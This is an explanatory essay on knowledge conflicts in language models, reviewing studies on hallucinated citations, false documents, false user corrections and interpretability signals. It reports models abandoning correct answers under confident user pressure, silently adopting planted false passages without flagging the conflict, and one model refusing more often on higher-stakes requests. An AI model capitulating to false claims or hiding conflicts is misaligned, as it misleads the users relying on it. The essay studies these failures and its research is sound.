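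Even the best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed one check or the other on about 30% of claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives separate figures for the research questions. Web search lowered Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had a similar rate of bad references, 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims lacked support, so at least 45% of its claims must have cited a real source that didn't support them.

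An unsupported claim can still be true. If a model recalls a fact correctly but cites the wrong paper, HalluHard counts the claim as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues also treat a quotation's presence in the cited source as evidence that the model drew on that source. This inference is reasonable for a long verbatim quotation, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance, but much weaker for a short answer like "Sweden", which appears in thousands of documents.

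HalluHard's rates don't apply to simple factual questions. Its topics are specialised, its answers contain many claims, and errors in one turn can carry over into the next. By contrast, Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. But that score counts correct answers, so it doesn't show how many of them the retrieved pages supported.

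## Experiments in which memory, documents and users disagree

Researchers use knowledge conflicts to find out which source a model relies on. They pick a question that the model can answer on its own, add a text with a different answer, such as a passage that gives Norway as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, and see which answer the model gives.

Two well-known studies of this kind seem to contradict each other. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave models fluent new passages in support of a wrong answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, compares the results. Longpre and colleagues' models kept their memorised answers about 47% of the time, whereas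 Xie and colleagues' models followed the text about 96% of the time. (Jeripity Venkata calls this a gap of 49 points, but that subtracts a rate of keeping from a rate of following. If models followed the text 96% of the time, they kept their answers at most 4% of the time, so the gap is at least 43 points.)

The passages may explain much of the difference. If someone replaces "Sweden" with "Norway" in a biography of Lindgren, the rest of the text will still mention Småland and Stockholm, and a model could treat the mismatch as a sign that "Norway" is wrong. A newly written passage could put her childhood on a farm outside Bergen, so that every detail fits Norway. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference in coherence but didn't test that explanation. The studies also used different models, which may respond differently to the same passage. Longpre and colleagues published before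 ChatGPT existed, while Xie and colleagues worked with models such as GPT-4.

### When following the text is right

Whether a model should follow its memory or the text depends on the case. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina are the football world champions. Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, so the model should drop its memorised answer if it reads about the match. A model should also follow the text when the user asks what the text claims, or when the text is a company's own record of something that no website mentions.

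A model should keep its memorised answer when the fact is stable and the text is wrong, perhaps because of a typing error or because someone planted it to mislead the model. But the model can't always distinguish a wrong text from one that reports a real change. For example, a sentence that gives a country a new capital could be reporting a real move, or it could be a mistake.

In most of the experiments below, the added text is deliberately false, so a model that ignored every document and kept its memorised answers would look perfect. The same model would be useless for reading the news. We also can't judge which answer is better by whether it is grounded, because the false answer is grounded in the supplied text and the true one may be grounded in a stored fact.

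### One false sentence and 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated and extended a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues, who had tested small, older models on capital cities. The new study used 31 open models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, from four families: GPT-2, Pythia, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. A typical prompt contains the statement "The capital of Poland is London", then a question about the capital of Poland, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" where the answer should go. An answer counts as memorised if it names Warsaw and as in-context if it names London.

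They made 47,299 such prompts by giving 218 countries the capitals of other countries, and added five smaller sets of questions:

| Question | Prompts | Memorised answers (average of 31 models) | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Country's official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
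| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |

Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, but they had also memorised more answers. Without the false sentence, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, they had no correct memorised answer to give instead. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had memorised at least 85% of the capitals and official languages, and for these two relations the correlation between size and giving the memorised answer was much weaker. Part of the effect of size therefore seems to come from storing more facts rather than relying on them more.

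A "memorised" answer may reflect more than recall of the exact fact. Models gave correct capitals and official languages about equally often, but when a false sentence contradicted the correct answer, they kept the language almost twice as often as the capital. The country's name may have supported the correct language alongside the stored fact, since "Poland" suggests "Polish".

Yu and colleagues found that models keep memorised answers more often for countries that appear often in the training text. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated frequency from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia, and found the same pattern in 17 of the 31 models. In the largest Pythia model, the share of memorised answers rose from 11% for the tenth of countries mentioned least often to 75% for the tenth mentioned most often.

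The Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed no such rise. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned even rare countries well, since they trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion, or that the frequency estimate doesn't match their training data. A simpler explanation for the 14-billion-parameter model is that it gave memorised answers at most 2.4% of the time for any tenth of the countries, so frequency could make little difference. But this doesn't explain why the same model showed no rise before fine-tuning, when it gave memorised answers 21–32% of the time.

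Fine-tuning had opposite effects in different model families. Averaged over the six kinds of question, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the "Instruct" versions of Ministral-3. It lowered the share by 5 points in the "Reasoning" versions of Ministral-3. On questions about book authors alone, the share fell by 60 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rose by 62 points in Ministral-3 Instruct of the same size.

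These models might behave differently in normal use. Fouilhé and colleagues gave them all plain text, without the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's, and let them write only ten tokens. This kept the comparison with the other models fair, but it left the reasoning models too few tokens to reason before answering.

Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim made all 31 models follow the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 before fine-tuning, the share of answers that followed the text rose from 39% to 97%.

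This supports the coherence explanation better than comparing Longpre with Xie does, because the facts and models are the same in both conditions. But a longer passage may mention the wrong answer more than once, and repetition alone has a large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model chose it over the true one 85–97% of the time. To isolate coherence, researchers would need to compare passages of the same length that mention the wrong answer equally often.

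### How the question changes the answer

Fouilhé and colleagues then kept the false sentence and changed how they asked the question. Besides the "Q:" and "A:" format, they used four unfinished sentences, including "The capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave the memorised capital 0% of the time in the question format, 71% with "The capital of Poland is" and 95% when "Of course" was added.

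That is the shift of 95 percentage points given in the body of the paper, the largest in any of the 31 models. The abstract gives a figure of 80, which probably describes a separate test on the Pythia models alone. In that test, the wording changed the share of in-context answers by 80 points or more, but the paper doesn't confirm that the abstract's figure comes from it. In the GPT-2 models, the wording changed the share of memorised answers by only 7 to 16 points.

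This large shift may be a sensible response to the prompts, since the wordings can be read as different requests. A statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading test, where the answer should come from the text, while "Of course" more naturally introduces something that everyone knows. Even so, a rate measured with one wording describes the model poorly. Someone who tested this Qwen3 model only with the question format would conclude that it ignores its memory, and someone who used only "Of course" would conclude that it ignores the text.

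The effects of irrelevant text are harder to justify. Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. When they put the filler before the false sentence instead, the share was only 41%. One would expect a model to rely more on a statement it has just read. In other model families, the filler often had the opposite effect, lowering the share by up to 39 points in Ministral-3 and 28 in Qwen3.

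They also tried the sentence "The capital of Poland is not London". This lowered the largest Pythia model's preference for the false capital from 51% to 9%. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, chose the false capital 96% of the time when the sentence affirmed it and 97% of the time when the sentence denied it. It was evidently copying a name, which would have looked like following the text in a test that used only the affirmative sentence.

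### Are there three kinds of conflict?

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three situations, or "regimes", each with its own main influence. The quality of the document matters most when a model sees a single document and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer. When the model has already committed to an answer, how firmly it has stored the fact matters most. When the task specifies a source, that specification is the main influence.

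To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA and gave five models a one-sentence "document" with a wrong answer, such as the name of another film's director. In one condition the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered the question in an earlier turn. The last two columns come from a separate test on 100 questions, in which the instructions named the source to use. These are the percentages of answers that followed the document:

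| Model | Document alone | After answering: obscure subjects | After answering: popular subjects | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

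(After an earlier answer, about a quarter of DeepSeek V3's replies gave neither the document's answer nor its own. In discussing safety, the paper gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results show that this is the rate for obscure ones.)

GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini gave nearly opposite answers to the same sentence and question, depending on whether the user asked them to answer from the document or from memory. Gemini rarely contradicted the document unless asked to answer from memory, so it must have been able to use its memory but not done so by default. Llama and DeepSeek were much worse at ignoring the document, even though they were told that it might contain errors.

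The boundary between the other two regimes is less convincing. The second turn of the conversation began with "New source disagrees", a warning that was absent from the document-alone prompt. The models may have resisted because of their earlier answer, the warning, or both. Jeripity Venkata also predicts that a fact's popularity should matter little when the document appears alone, but Llama followed the document for 95% of obscure subjects and only 72% of popular ones. Fouilhé and colleagues also found an effect of frequency in 17 models, contrary to this prediction, even though those models too were given one false statement and had not answered earlier.

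Without a document, accuracy ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5, so a model that switched answers was often giving up a wrong one. When one version of the test reminded Llama of its earlier answer within a single prompt, Llama abandoned 83% of its wrong answers but only 57% of its right ones. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two rates. The three regimes are a good reason not to compare rates from dissimilar experiments, but they predict the results only roughly.

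### Facts that change over time

A model's memory can also conflict with itself, because its training text may name several prime ministers of the same country or take both sides of a dispute. Marjanović and colleagues (2024) tested whether documents persuade a model more easily in such cases, using DynamicQA, a set of questions about static, changing and disputed facts. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that they found contradicting text persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that change often. One might expect the opposite, since a model's memory is more likely to be divided about facts that change.

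How often a fact changes in the world predicted how easily a text would persuade the model. The result doesn't show that conflict within the model's memory predicts persuasion. Marjanović and colleagues measured that conflict more directly with semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. Jeripity Venkata quotes correlations with persuasion from their study, with sizes of 0.27 for how changeable a fact is, 0.10 for its popularity and 0.003 for semantic entropy. The last is effectively zero, and even 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

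Still, this result is inconvenient for anyone who uses documents to keep a model up to date. A news report is most useful for facts that have changed since training, and the models tended not to follow the text on those facts.

Augenstein also cautions that artificial tests exaggerate the problem. When her group collected real web evidence for and against claims, it found fewer conflicts with the models' memory than in artificial datasets, and fewer cases in which a model moved away from what the text supported. The rates in conflict experiments therefore describe what models do once a conflict arises, and can't be used to estimate how often users encounter one.

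### Telling the user about a conflict

A model can point out that its sources disagree instead of silently choosing one. This helps the user whichever source is right. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five recent models point out such disagreements: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Luo and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from a benchmark that Xie and colleagues had built on PopQA, from FaithEval (science questions with blatantly false evidence) and from advanced exams in health, psychology and economics. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. The models then read a passage supporting a wrong option, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and chose an answer. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether they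 had pointed out the conflict in their justification and in the reasoning before it.

On every set except FaithEval, the models usually chose the passage's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the correct answer most often. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications mentioned it. The psychology passages misled the models most often, and the models were least likely to flag them.

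The reasoning of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict substantially more often than their justifications did. Many chat interfaces hide the reasoning by default, so a user could receive the passage's answer without seeing that the reasoning had mentioned a conflict. Claude's justifications mentioned conflicts more often than its reasoning did.

In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were more likely to keep the correct answer. Luo and colleagues describe two ways that models abandon it. In "silent adoption", the more common, the model follows the passage without flagging the conflict. In "flagged adoption", most visible in Gemini and Qwen, it points out the conflict but follows the passage anyway. Flagged adoption seems much less serious. The prompt didn't tell the models which source to use, so following the passage was defensible, and a user who has read the warning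 can check the answer.

Luo and colleagues also put false documents into realistic requests. In one, a young man has a stab wound to the chest and needs fluid drained from around his heart, but the document recommends draining the space around his lungs. The user asks for help with personal study notes or, in a higher-stakes version, with an emergency department's protocol. Across such requests, only GPT-5.4 and Claude were less likely to do the task when the stakes were higher. Overall, the models flagged conflicts about equally often whether the stakes were high or low. GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the false claim. Claude refused more often and, when it complied, was less likely to mention the conflict.

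Plausibility made a bigger difference: the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible. This is partly built into the scale, because the five models themselves gave the scores, and the top score was for documents that agree with established knowledge. A model that treats a document as true has no conflict to report. Still, the result suggests that a model can reliably pick the right option in an exam and yet accept the opposite claim in a well-written article. In those cases the model has not detected the error, so an instruction to disclose conflicts might not help.

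### False corrections from users

Users can contradict a model as well as documents can. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a model accepts a user's false correction. They started with 1,500 short factual questions and, for each model, used only those that it answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model, confidently asserted a plausible wrong answer, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. The researchers saved the conversation as soon as the model adopted the wrong answer, and then asked the question again, either in the same conversation or in a new one. These are the results for four of the eight small models that they ran themselves:

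| Model | Adopted the wrong answer | Correct when asked again in the same conversation | Correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 300 of 313 (95.8%) | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62 of 67 (92.5%) | 100% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 199 of 241 (82.6%) | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 159 of 287 (55.4%) | 89.9% | 95.0% |

The Llama and DeepSeek models abandoned correct answers under pressure almost equally often. DeepSeek later returned to the correct answer every time. Llama rarely did so within the same conversation, though it could still produce most of the correct answers in a new one.

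The table overstates the effect of the conversation history alone, because in the new conversation the user also told the model to answer independently, using its own knowledge. Dutta and colleagues ran a control in which the final prompt was always the same and included an instruction to disregard earlier claims. Llama answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation, and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in this control showed no statistically reliable difference.

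A model that fails to recover doesn't always repeat the false answer. In an earlier set of 126 cases with the full conversation, models gave the correct answer 68 times, endorsed the false one 20 times, hedged or declined 36 times, and gave some other answer twice. Models repeated the false claim in 70 of 167 cases when the conversation asserted it, but in only 13 when the same history appeared as an unverified quotation.

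The high adoption rates are partly due to the script. Two of the researchers independently wrote six other messages each, and these lowered adoption by an average of 13, 22 and 29 points in the three models tested, compared with the standard message. The questions also had faults. The researchers checked 690 of them, along with their wrong answers, and 457 passed. On 300 checked questions, Llama 3.2 3B still adopted the wrong answer 93% of the time, but it recovered in the same conversation in 29% of cases instead of 8%. Some of these questions came from a different selection, so the two recovery rates aren't strictly comparable.

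The models in the table are also small, and Dutta and colleagues ran them in compressed form. Starting a new conversation did not help six larger hosted models. In 87 cases of adoption by these models, the model was correct 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one.

Starting again can also lose correct answers when the user is right. Dutta and colleagues tested an automatic safeguard that ran whenever a model reversed its answer. It asked the model the question in two wordings, each in a new conversation, and returned the answer only if both replies agreed. On two models, the safeguard reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. On a separate set of genuine corrections, it reduced correct answers from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations left out the user's evidence as well as the pressure. A test with only false corrections would have shown a small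 improvement and missed this loss.

### Documents that contradict each other

A search program may also return documents that disagree with each other. Earlier studies had found that models tend to choose the passage that agrees with their memory, is more relevant to the question, or repeats what other passages say, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). Schuster and colleagues asked whether a passage's source matters too.

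The study used invented people, buildings, events and other things, so that the models had no stored facts about them. Each of the 7,440 conflicts was a pair of tables about the same thing that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The sources, also invented, were newspapers, government agencies, private individuals and social media users such as "@GrantedMortal7505". Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour an option because of its position.

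To isolate the effect of the source, they compared the probability of an answer with and without the attributions:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives table A's answer a probability of 0.5 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.8 when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 0.3.

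All the models favoured information with a source over information without one. In their combined rankings, governments came first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

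It is reasonable to trust a civil registry over an anonymous user about someone's nationality, but less reasonable to choose between two tables when neither has a source. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with the option "Can't be answered", which was the only justified answer for the unsourced tables. Most of the models seldom chose it. OLMo-2 7B gave it an average probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%. Adding sources usually changed these probabilities little, although it lowered Qwen2.5 32B's to 46% and raised Qwen2.5 14B's from 46% to 56%.

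Asking a model which sources it trusts is also an unreliable way to predict which ones it will follow. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually favoured the same source as in the conflicts, and more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, they showed a significant preference for one source when asked and for the other in the conflicts.

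Models that preferred information from institutions could come to favour a less credible source when its information was repeated. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

In all these conflicts, either answer is grounded in a supplied text, so finding the chosen answer in one of the documents doesn't help a reader tell whether it is true. The number of documents that agree is useful only if they are independent. Five newspapers that each checked a birth record are better evidence than one, but five copies of the same blog post are no better than one copy, and a search program can easily return either.

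## Interventions inside the model: choosing between memory and text

If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, a model will usually answer "Warsaw", from memory, or "London", from the prompt. Counting these answers shows only which source the model followed. To find out how it came to follow that source, researchers have traced such prompts through the model's layers with the methods they use to study recall.

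As in ordinary recall, MLPs can add information about Warsaw to the state at "Poland", and attention can then bring it to the last position. Attention can also copy "London" from the false sentence. The state at the last position is a sum of everything the attention heads and MLPs have added to it, so both capitals can gain support in the same run. The model converts this state into a score for each token, and the gap between two scores determines their relative probability:

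P(Warsaw) / P(London) = e^(score of Warsaw − score of London)

A gap of 2 makes "Warsaw" about 7.4 times as probable as "London". Because the state is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head contributed to the gap.

### Scaling one attention head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, did this for the 384 heads of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They call a head a memory head if it mainly raises the score of the memorised capital, and an in-context head if it mainly raises the score of the capital given in the prompt. They used 200 prompts to choose one head of each kind, then multiplied that head's output by a fixed factor while the model answered 62,992 questions.

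The most effective change was to multiply the memory head's output by −0.7, which reverses its contribution. Suppose the gap is 2 in favour of "Warsaw" and the head contributes 3 of it (invented figures). Its contribution becomes −2.1, so the gap becomes 2 − 3 − 2.1 = −3.1, and "London" is now about 22 times as probable as "Warsaw". (This ignores any effect on later layers.) In the experiment, the share of answers giving the prompt's capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share giving the memorised capital fell from 43% to 4%. (The abstract gives 88% instead of 86.2%.)

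Getting the model to answer from memory was harder. Amplifying the same head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%, perhaps because the MLPs also have to supply the fact.

The name "memory head" is also too broad. Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights and found that it mostly promotes words connected with places, such as "Italian", "Greek" and "Brazil". When they applied the same heads and factors to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer in-context answers and more invalid ones.

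Part of the large effect on capitals may come from a change in how the model phrased its answers. Before the intervention, about 31% of answers gave neither capital, and most of these just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Afterwards only about 10% gave neither, and the number of answers beginning "The capital of [country]" rose from 7,961 to 57,440. The model often repeated the false sentence almost word for word. Reversing the head may therefore have encouraged copying in general, as well as weakening the memorised answer.

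### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the prompt changes. They gave a small Gemma model questions about capitals with no false text, with one false sentence, or with a coherent passage supporting the false answer. (Their questions come from the dataset that Fouilhé and colleagues later used under the name ParaConflict.)

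Without false text, knocking out almost any layer's attention or MLP made the memorised capital less probable. With the coherent passage, knocking out almost any of them made it *more* probable. Single heads could switch as well. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much knocking them out changed the probability of the prompt's answer when there was one false sentence. Two of the top four had the opposite effect with a coherent passage. Knocking out one of these raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 in the first case and lowered it by 0.17 in the second. (They call these "context heads", but a head whose removal favours the prompt's answer would normally be a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

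They explain this with a small mathematical model in which one head both recalls and copies. The head attends to the subject, which lets it retrieve the stored answer, and to a word in the text that it can copy. The model produces the word from the text if

e^C₁ × C₃ > e^C₂ × C₄

where C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the word and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the stored answer. With C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2 (invented figures), the two sides are 7.4 and 5.4, so the model copies "London". If a different prompt lowers C₁ to 1.5, the left side falls to 4.5 and the model answers "Warsaw". The head's weights are the same in both cases.

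This also makes it hard to change several heads at once, because altering an early head changes the input to later ones. With coherent passages, the best single intervention raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12 and the best three raised it to 0.24, but the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues therefore run the model twice, saving the outputs of selected heads during a normal run and adding scaled copies of them during the second.

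This intervention raised Gemma's accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4% on six kinds of question accompanied by coherent false passages, close to the 78.1% it achieved with no false text. Telling the model to answer from memory gave 10.5%. The passages did not contain the correct answers, so they must have come from the weights, although the model could have reached some of them by heuristics rather than by recalling the fact. Evidently, a model can still have an answer available when it almost never gives it.

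### When the two answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the first tokens of the memorised capital and the false one at each layer, at the last position of each prompt. They tested four conditions with 500 prompts each, varying whether the prompt included irrelevant text and whether it stated or denied the false claim. In every model family, the two probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

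The preference could exist earlier in a form the logit lens can't detect. The test also covers only the last position, so it would miss a change in what the model retrieves at the country's name.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found such a change in models that accept both text and images. They gave the models a false statement about a person, building or artwork, followed by a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. The models generally gave more memorised answers when the question used a picture. The largest difference was for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, which gave the memorised country for 2% of the buildings that were named and 83% of those that were pictured.

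To find out why, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the false text in the early layers of three models. This made the memorised answer more probable, but most of the increase disappeared when they also held the MLP outputs at the name to their values from the normal run. So early attention to the text seems to weaken the MLPs' recall of the stored fact.

The models need more layers to work out what a picture shows, and by then the MLPs have already retrieved the fact. When the researchers moved the picture's state from a later layer back to the first one, giving the model more layers to process it, the share of memorised answers fell to near the level for names.

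The false text can therefore weaken recall before the two answers compete at the last position, but only if the text comes before the subject's name. The size of the effect varies between models, and a larger Gemma model treated names and pictures almost alike.

### Fakepedia and answers that follow false text

In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's internal activity could be used to tell if an answer came from the supplied text. They built Fakepedia, a collection of encyclopedia-style paragraphs that support false claims. For example, one paragraph describes Nintendo as the developer of iOS 8, an Apple operating system for the iPhone.

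They call an answer "grounded" if it follows the supplied text, even when the text is false. The grounded answer here is "Nintendo". The correct answer, "Apple", counts as ungrounded, although it may well be grounded in a stored fact. Any other answer that doesn't follow the text, including a wrong guess, is ungrounded too.

They started with 5,327 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. For each, they chose four false answers of the right type to which the model gave very low probability, so it would be unlikely to produce them without using the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote the paragraphs. After automatic filtering, 6,090 remained. In a sample of 100, human annotators judged that 97% stated the false fact and did not support the true one.

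A harder version implies the false fact in two steps. One paragraph says that Yahoo makes the system software of the Wii U games console and that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer. The grounded answer to "Who makes the iPod Nano?" is therefore Yahoo.

Monea and colleagues adapted causal tracing to compare the two kinds of answer in GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Causal tracing usually adds random noise to the subject, but they found that the results depended heavily on the type and amount of noise, so they replaced the subject's tokens with a meaningless marker instead. They also restored all the layers at one position together, which made the analysis 48 times faster in GPT-2 XL but meant it could not show which layer mattered. Replacing the subject lowered the probability of the model's original answer, such as "Apple" or "Nintendo", and they measured how much of that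 loss was recovered by restoring each position.

For ungrounded answers, the MLPs at the last token of the subject had a large effect, as Meng and colleagues had found for recall. For grounded answers, no single component stood out. Monea and colleagues conclude that following the text is a more distributed process. Another possible reason is that the method damages only the subject, while an answer copied from the paragraph may depend more on other words. This kind of tracing is poorly suited to finding where the model processes those words.

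They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart, using 4,000 GPT-2 XL answers, half of them grounded. Its input was 18 tracing effects, for attention, MLPs and full internal states at six types of position. It classified 92.8% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. A version that used only the probabilities from the original and damaged runs reached 76.3%. The effects of the MLPs at the last subject token were the most useful input.

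However, a reader can tell these answers apart without a classifier, because only "Nintendo" matches the paragraph. The classifier would be useful when the paragraph correctly names Apple, since the answer alone can't show whether it came from memory or the paragraph. Monea and colleagues did not test this case, and they warn that the classifier may perform differently outside their setup.

### A signal in a little-used part of the state

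*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a signal that is easier to compute. Some directions in a model's internal state, which researchers call the "dark space", have very little effect on the next token's scores because the final conversion into scores gives them almost no weight. The logit lens uses the same conversion, so it largely misses them too.

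To test whether models use this space to process text, Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled its contents between positions in four consecutive layers, leaving the rest of each state in place. As a control, they shuffled enough other directions to do similar damage to the model's general ability to predict text. The table gives the share of questions on which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 preferred the expected answer. In the first two tests, the expected answer was the false one in the passage. The other three tests asked yes/no factual questions without a passage.

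| Test | No change | Dark space shuffled | Other directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (follow the passage) | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| ConflictQA (follow the passage) | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| Cities (recall) | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Sports (recall) | 95% | 93% | 81% |
| Celebrities (recall) | 96% | 95% | 80% |

Shuffling the dark space greatly reduced the model's use of passages but left its recall almost intact. The effect was milder in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which fell from 83% to 65% on NQ-Swap.

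When the models stopped following the passage, the memorised answer became more probable, but so did an unrelated wrong answer of the same type, by almost the same amount. Evidence that a model is ignoring the text therefore does not show that it has recalled a fact.

The researchers measure reliance on the text by the share of the state that lies in this space:

dark share = length of the dark part / length of the whole state

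A low share suggests that the model makes little use of the text. Their detector, DarkLens, combines this share with a measure of how much the MLPs change the predicted next token. It needs only the run that produces the answer, whereas causal tracing needs many extra runs.

They tested it on long answers and summaries from six open models. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful response as more suspicious than a faithful one, ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 (guessing would give 0.5). It beat most other detectors in most tests, though sometimes only narrowly. On the test where it scored 0.77, a simple measure based on the probability of the model's own words scored 0.75.

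### Could such a signal warn a user?

A reliable internal signal that an answer probably came from memory could help with post-rationalised citations. If a chatbot linked to a page despite this signal, it could tell the user to open the page before relying on the link. The warning would require access to the model's internal states, which for most commercial chatbots only the developer has.

A warning that an answer is ungrounded would be weak evidence about whether it is true. In Fakepedia, an ungrounded answer is often the correct one, and Kuleshova and colleagues note that their detector won't flag a model that faithfully repeats a false document. The warning also wouldn't distinguish exact recall from a heuristic answer or a guess, since all three can be ungrounded in this sense.

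Even an accurate detector could give mostly false alarms if few answers came from memory. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers came from memory, and a detector was right 92.8% of the time for both kinds of answer. It would flag about 46 of those 50, but also about 68 of the 950 that came from the text. Only about 40% of its warnings would be right, and a detector with the accuracy of DarkLens would do worse.

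It is also unclear whether these signals work for ordinary questions. The Fakepedia detector used an old model and artificial conflicts between text and memory, and DarkLens was tested on longer responses. When a search program finds a page that correctly says Lindgren was born in Sweden, the page and the model's memory agree. To test a detector on such cases, researchers could record its signal with the original page, change the birthplace on the page to Norway and ask the question again. If the detector works, answers it had traced to the page should usually change to "Norway", and answers it had traced to memory should usually stay the same.

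## Deployed systems and the people who rely on them

Most people who ask a chatbot a factual question see only the answer and perhaps some links. Outside auditors can't see the model's internal states either, so they ask the chatbot questions as a user would and check the answers against what they know to be true.

### Twenty-two questions a day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first results of such an audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. Every day for ten weeks, it asked five chatbots the same 22 questions. Some were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. If each chatbot answered each question once a day, that would make about 7,700 answers (22 × 5 × 70). Full Fact's staff graded the answers by hand, using benchmark answers and five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about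 sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Their most serious recurring fault was presenting old information as current. Several also gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They did not always name their sources, and in a few cases they were clearly inconsistent.

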